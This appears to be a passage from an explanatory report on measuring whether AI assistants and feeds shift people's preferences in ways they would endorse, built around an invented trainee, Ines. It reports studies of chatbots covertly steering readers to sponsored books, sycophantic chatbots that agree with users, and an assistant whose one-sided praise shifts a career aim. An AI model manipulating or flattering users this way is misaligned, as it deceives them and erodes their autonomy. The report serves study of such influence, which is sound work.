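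A recommendation that prompts people to reflect on themselves can still mislead them. Brown's other character, Farah, thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and is annoyed to find her feed full of content for conservative women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and sees less of her family to try to change that. But the system may have been responding to the neighborhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommender systems to include an explanation of what "users like you" means, and to give people more control, for example by letting them say what they want to see. But if House had specified all her own playlists, she might never have seen the one that made her think.

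Some experimental evidence also suggests benefits. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which long conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many of the believers could welcome this change of belief by their own standards, since they already wanted to know the truth. However, *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomized trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

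*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that people will need AI to cope with increasingly complicated choices, but that systems that steer them towards supposedly good outcomes will erode their autonomy. Such steering is modeled on the "nudge", which arranges choices to change what people do without removing any option, as when an employer enrolls everyone in a pension unless they opt out. Koralus thinks AI should instead ask questions, as Socrates did, and let people reach their own conclusions.

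The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were close to this ideal. They made no recommendations but still shifted people's priorities temporarily, perhaps because they had to choose which considerations to mention. So asking questions doesn't remove the influence. But participants' values did not become more alike, which should reassure Koralus, who worries about AI shaping a collective mind. An assistant that asked Ines what she would miss about hospice work would still influence her, but in the way the mother's question influences the would-be oncologist.

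## How can the gap between endorsed aims and AI-shaped preferences be measured?

Ines could be equally pleased with her plans after a good question or after a year of praise. To tell these influences apart, we have to compare her present preferences with something else, such as what she wishes she wanted, what she would say if she knew more, or what she would have wanted without the assistant. There are at least five such comparisons. Researchers have used some of them on thousands of people, while others are mainly inferred from the philosophers' accounts.

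### What people do and what they want to want

Frankfurt's account supports comparing the desires that move a person with the desires she wants to be moved by. Researchers do this by recording what people do, asking what they would like to do, and measuring the difference. If someone watches 120 minutes of video a night and wants to watch 30, the gap is 90 minutes.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate this gap from the 2020 experiment with phone limits that Brown's argument draws on. They tracked screen time on the phones of about 2,000 American adults. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Participants would also pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. Allcott and colleagues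 fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that, without self-control problems, people would spend 31 percent less time on social media, a reduction of 48 minutes a day. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent, so Ines would be towards the top of the range.

The participants came through Facebook advertisements and did not represent American adults as a whole. The experiment also took place before short videos became as common as they are now. Allcott and colleagues add that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it, so a gap doesn't show that someone would be better off without the product.

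A platform could use the same comparison to decide what to recommend. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both kinds of answer and used them to recommend one article to each person in a new group. For 2,504 of these people, the two models produced different recommendations. When the system recommended what people actually wanted, 52 percent chose to read the article, compared with 40 percent when it recommended what they would ideally want.

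Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Those given articles they actually wanted enjoyed them more, but those given articles they would ideally want felt better off afterwards (3.9 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and would pay more for the service. A platform that counted only clicks would have chosen the system that left people feeling worse off. This was a single article, though, and we don't know whether people would keep reading their ideal articles for a year.

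On a real feed, the gap was less consistent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Ranking by engagement therefore doesn't always give people less of what they say they want.

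Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest. It was less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Wanting to see such attacks is a first-order desire, even if a person states it calmly in a survey. To learn whether users endorsed this desire, the researchers would have had to ask users whether they were glad to have it. Asking what people would "ideally" want to read comes closer to that question.

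People may also say what they think they ought to say. To reduce this problem, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to choose a news feed for an invented person. The participants found the feeds they chose more satisfying than one designed to maximize engagement, and the chosen feeds drew on more reliable sources. But people may choose worthier news for someone else than they would want for themselves. Kim and colleagues were studying how people understand the gap, so they left out four volunteers who didn't show one, and their results can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

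*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against replacing behavior with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they prefer. It recommends that algorithms use both, along with other signs of a person's state of mind. Asking can also create the preference that the researcher wants to measure. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and starts wanting to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. If the colleague had been running a survey, he would have recorded a gap between her career and her preferences that his question had created.

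The biggest limitation is that people who are content with their preferences show no gap. Ines wants the clinic job and wants to want it, so this comparison gives us no reason to examine the assistant's influence.

### Telling people how a preference arose

Christman's condition is that a person would not feel alienated from a desire if she considered how it arose. This suggests a more direct approach, which is to ask Ines what she wants, tell her what the assistant did, and ask again.

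In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, where sponsored books merely appeared near the top, 22 percent of people chose one. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61 percent did. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used this chatbot reported any bias.

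Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Around a third kept the book, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it gave it up.

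The chatbot therefore had a large effect on what people chose, and most of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the promotion. They may have liked their books, since a sponsored book can be good. But the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have chosen without the chatbot. Someone who would have preferred that other book might still have thought the sponsored one was worth more than a dollar.

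We also can't assume that those who gave up their book had reconsidered its merits. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation. The drop was just as large in a group who had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books and had seen labels on them. Many people in this group hadn't taken in the labels, so the explanation may still have been new to them. But some people probably just disliked having been steered.

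The results for opinions are more discouraging, since warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants. This may be because a warning that an assistant is biased is less specific than a list of the books it promoted. It may also be because a person can quickly give up a book, but may think she holds an opinion because of the arguments she has just written for it.

Researchers could easily collect more evidence of this kind, because they often end AI experiments by telling participants what was done to them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel. Afterwards, the researchers explained that they had decided in advance whether the chatbot would agree with the participants, so its view was not a real judgment of their conduct. Repeating the main questions after such an explanation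 would show whether people still thought they had been in the right.

Outside an experiment, someone has to find out what happened before they can tell the person. In Ines's case, they would have to go through a year of chats and compare the replies about clinics with the replies about hospices. Her answer would also depend on how they described the pattern. She would probably react differently to "the assistant encouraged you" than to "the assistant manipulated you", even though both could describe the same messages.

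### Taking away the reason

The test we derived from Moran's account is whether a desire would lapse if the person gave up her reasons for it. To run it, a researcher would ask for her reasons, find one that is false or no longer applies, tell her so, and measure the desire again.

There is much less evidence for this measure. *Constructive Alignment* mentions earlier research by the same team in which students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate popular theories, and changed when the researchers corrected those theories. This shows that some preferences change when people lose a belief that supports them, but not how to recognize a preference that an AI system is sustaining, so for now that use of the measure is an inference from Moran.

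A good experiment would need a control group, because any bad news about the clinic might make Ines less enthusiastic. Suppose half the trainees who want clinic jobs for the regular hours learn that the clinics open on Saturdays, and the other half learn that the staff kitchen is tiny. If enthusiasm falls equally in both groups, it probably didn't depend much on the hours. The news would have to be true. Researchers could instead ask people to imagine losing a reason, but people often predict their own reactions badly.

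Even then, the result can be hard to interpret. Ines also wants the job for the skill and the rent, so she could reasonably still want it without the good hours. Researchers would have to test each reason, and she might find new ones along the way. Even if she stopped wanting the job when the hours turned out to be bad, this wouldn't show why hours had come to matter so much to her.

### Earlier answers and a comparison group

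None of these comparisons directly measures how much the assistant changed Ines. To measure that, we need to know what she wanted before she used the assistant and what she would have wanted without it. Historical conditions such as Mele's and Christman's give us a reason to care about this, and the limit on influence in *Constructive Alignment* depends on such a comparison.

Someone has to record the earlier answer at the time, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were. The earlier and later questions also have to match. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned people to chatbots and surveyed them every week. In one analysis, the researchers left out a question from the start of the study because it was about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly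 questions were about each person's own chatbot. Similarly, if Ines rated "private nursing" last year and "the clinic job" this year, we couldn't subtract one rating from the other.

Weekly questions also show when a change happened. But asking Ines about cosmetic clinics fifty times in a year would give her fifty occasions to think about them.

The trainee's earlier answers can't show whether the assistant caused the change, because she also got older, worked nights and paid rent. To find out, we need to randomly assign some trainees to use the assistant and others to go without it. If trainees chose for themselves, those who already cared about money might be more likely to install an assistant that talked about salaries.

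Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this method on nearly 5,000 American users of X in 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made their political opinions more conservative. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm did not significantly affect which party people identified with.

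This is good evidence that the feed influenced people's opinions, but it doesn't show whether they would endorse the change, which the experiment wasn't designed to test. A user might think the algorithm had helped her understand the issues better, or she might be appalled that it had changed her views.

The comparison group also determines what we learn. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people who wrote with the assistant shifted their attitudes more than people who read the same suggestions as ordinary text, so part of the effect came from writing with the assistant. For Ines, we could compare her assistant with no assistant, with an equally warm assistant that encouraged every career, or with a human tutor.

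### Asking again after time away

Elster's test for adaptive preferences was to see what happens when a person's circumstances change back. To apply this to AI, we could ask Ines to stop using the assistant for a month, then ask what she wants and whether she regrets anything she did under its influence. If her desire for the clinic job has faded, we could also put Frankfurt's question about caring to her by asking whether she wants the desire back.

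Time away can weaken a habit. In another part of their experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The payments were an outside influence whose effect continued after they stopped, and many of the participants had wanted to cut down anyway, so persistence alone doesn't show that an influence was bad.

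Stopping an influence may not undo the change it caused, however. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, their political opinions did not shift back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had also found no political effect from turning the algorithm off, but the feeds may have influenced users' opinions before the experiments began.

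The two results on X come from different people, and those who already used the chronological feed, only about a quarter of the sample, may have been unusual. Even so, the asymmetry is a serious problem for judging an influence by what happens when it stops. If Ines still wants the clinic job after a month without the assistant, this may be because the assistant led her to make friends at the clinic and join its mailing list, which could sustain the desire without further praise.

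*Who's in Charge?* could count regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. It would be better to ask every user on a fixed date whether they would undo a particular decision, ideally before they know how it turned out.

### Ines in numbers

Suppose that Ines had joined an experiment with 200 trainees at the start of her second year. Half, including Ines, received her assistant, and the other half received a version that answered only pharmacology questions. Everyone rated how much they wanted to work in a cosmetic clinic, from 0 to 10, and both groups started with an average of 3. These figures are invented.

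She watches 120 minutes a night and wants to watch 30, so the feed fails the comparison that Frankfurt supports. But we don't know that the feed caused the gap. If similar students without the app watched 100 minutes of television and also wanted to watch 30, the feed would account for only about 20 of her 90 unwanted minutes.

Her career aim gives a different result for each comparison:

| Comparison | Result for the clinic job | How well established the measure is |
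|---|---|---|
| Wanting the job, and wanting to want it | 8 and 8 | Established for feeds |
| Before and after she learns of the constant praise | 8, then 5 | Tried with purchases and opinions; for career aims, inferred from Christman |
| Before and after she loses a reason | 8, then 4 | Mainly inferred from Moran |
| Last year and now | 3, then 8 | Established as a way to find a change |
| Trainees with and without the assistant | Averages of 6 and 4 | Established as a way to find an influence |
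| Before and after a month away | 8, then 7, with no regret | Tried with feeds; as a test of endorsement, inferred from Elster |

The comparison in the first row shows nothing wrong, because Ines wants the job as much as she wants to want it. The gap would still be zero if the assistant had raised both numbers from 3 to 8.

Learning about the praise lowers her desire for the job to 5. If we then ask how much she wants to want the job, she says 5 again, so she endorses her desire as fully as before, but the desire is weaker. She may have reconsidered the clinic, but she may also be annoyed with the assistant or have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. We could ask again a month later, when the annoyance has worn off. If she then says 7, the drop was mostly due to annoyance.

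Ines gave the rating of 4 earlier, before anyone had told her about the praise. A friend had said that the clinic opened on Saturdays, and her rating fell from 8 to 4. It returned to 8 when she found out that the friend was thinking of a different clinic. Her desire clearly depends on the hours, so it meets Moran's standard. It also depends partly on praise she hadn't noticed, because the praise made the hours matter more to her.

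Comparing the groups shows that the assistant had an average effect of 2 points. Trainees without it also rose, from 3 to 4, perhaps because everyone's rent went up. Ines rose by 5 points, but we can't say that the assistant caused 4 of them and the rent caused 1, because her year may have been more expensive than other people's. An average effect of 2 could also mean that the assistant moved half the trainees by 4 points and the rest not at all, and we don't know which half she belongs to.

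After a month away, she is at 7 and regrets nothing. If we measured only this, we would probably conclude that the assistant had done very little.

No single measure is enough. The group comparison can show that the assistant influenced the trainees, but not what any of them thinks of that influence. Telling Ines about the praise gives us her opinion, but we need the comparison to know whether what we are telling her is important. Relying on one number could also mislead people, because the company could truthfully report that Ines fully endorses her aim and has no regrets, while a critic could truthfully report that her interest in the clinic more than doubled in a year.

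The order of the measures also matters, because Ines can't unlearn what she is told about the praise, and knowing about it will affect everything she says afterwards. It would be sensible to record her ratings throughout the year, compare the groups, and test her reasons before telling her what the assistant did. She should still be told in the end, since the experiment would otherwise leave her unaware of it, as the assistant did.

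### A change is not yet a wrong

The group comparison is the strongest evidence that the assistant changed what trainees want, but the 2-point difference doesn't measure harm. Suppose another experiment sent half the trainees to spend a month with an experienced hospice nurse, and their interest in hospice work rose by 2 points more than everyone else's. The statistics would be the same, but hardly anyone would say that the nurse had wronged them.

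*Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction. It points out that technology usually changes what people do, and that such a change is disempowering only if it distorts their view of reality or leads them away from their values. Even losing a skill may be harmless. People who navigate by GPS can no longer find their way by the stars, but they are no less able to go where they want.

The comparison group's average of 4 doesn't show what people really want either, because friends, parents and advertisements still influence trainees who don't have the assistant. If a hospital ran a misleading recruitment campaign that year, those trainees could have more reason than the assistant's users to object to what influenced them.

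An assistant may also have influenced trainees even if the average difference between the groups is zero. Suppose it praises whichever job a trainee mentions first. If half mention clinics and half mention hospices, it pushes the two halves in opposite directions. The average then barely changes, although the assistant may have influenced every trainee as strongly as one that favours a single job. To detect this, researchers would have to look at how widely the answers spread, or at whether early remarks predict later aims better in one group than in the other.

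To call the 2-point shift a wrong, we need to know how the assistant produced it and what the trainees would say about it. An assistant that accurately explained what each job was like could have shifted the averages by the same amount. The objection that Ines's assistant gave one-sided, uninformative praise is based on reading its replies.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that ordinary preference data can't capture this difference. If someone puts career before relationships, the data look the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. They want AI systems to represent why people hold their values, so that we can distinguish a change a person would endorse after reflection from drift or manipulation. They admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical. If a system had recorded that Ines once wanted hospice work because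 she thought dying people deserve good nurses, we could ask whether she had rejected that reason or just stopped thinking about it.

### Written principles and how to check them

Developers also try to shape a model's behavior with written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Who's in Charge?* explains that training now often uses examples generated from such documents, but that human feedback is still central and most of it captures short-term preferences.

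Edelman and colleagues are skeptical of relying on text alone. They say the Model Spec and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles) state values in ordinary language without any theory of what values are, which leaves the model to work out what the words mean. They criticize the form of such documents, so a particular document could still contain good rules about influence.

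It would be reasonable to require a model to influence people only in ways they would endorse on reflection. But to check whether a model follows this rule, a developer would have to decide what to ask people, when to ask, and what to tell them first. For example, the developer would record Ines's endorsement of her new aim as 8 if it asked her now, but as 5 if it told her about the praise first. If it had asked her a year ago whether she would endorse coming to want the clinic job, she would have said no.

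*Constructive Alignment* leaves the same decisions open. It says designers must still choose how to measure a person's dissatisfaction and which parts of the past to treat as open to revision, and it describes these as choices about values as well as method.

Much of the checking would also have to happen outside the conversation. No single chat with Ines contains last year's 3 or the other trainees' average of 4, and if the model asked her at the end of each session whether she was happy with its influence, she would say yes. A developer who wanted to know more would need to follow some users for months, with their consent, and give a randomly chosen group a different version of the assistant. Companies already compare versions this way to see which people use more, so they could also ask those people what they want from their lives and whether they are glad they want it.
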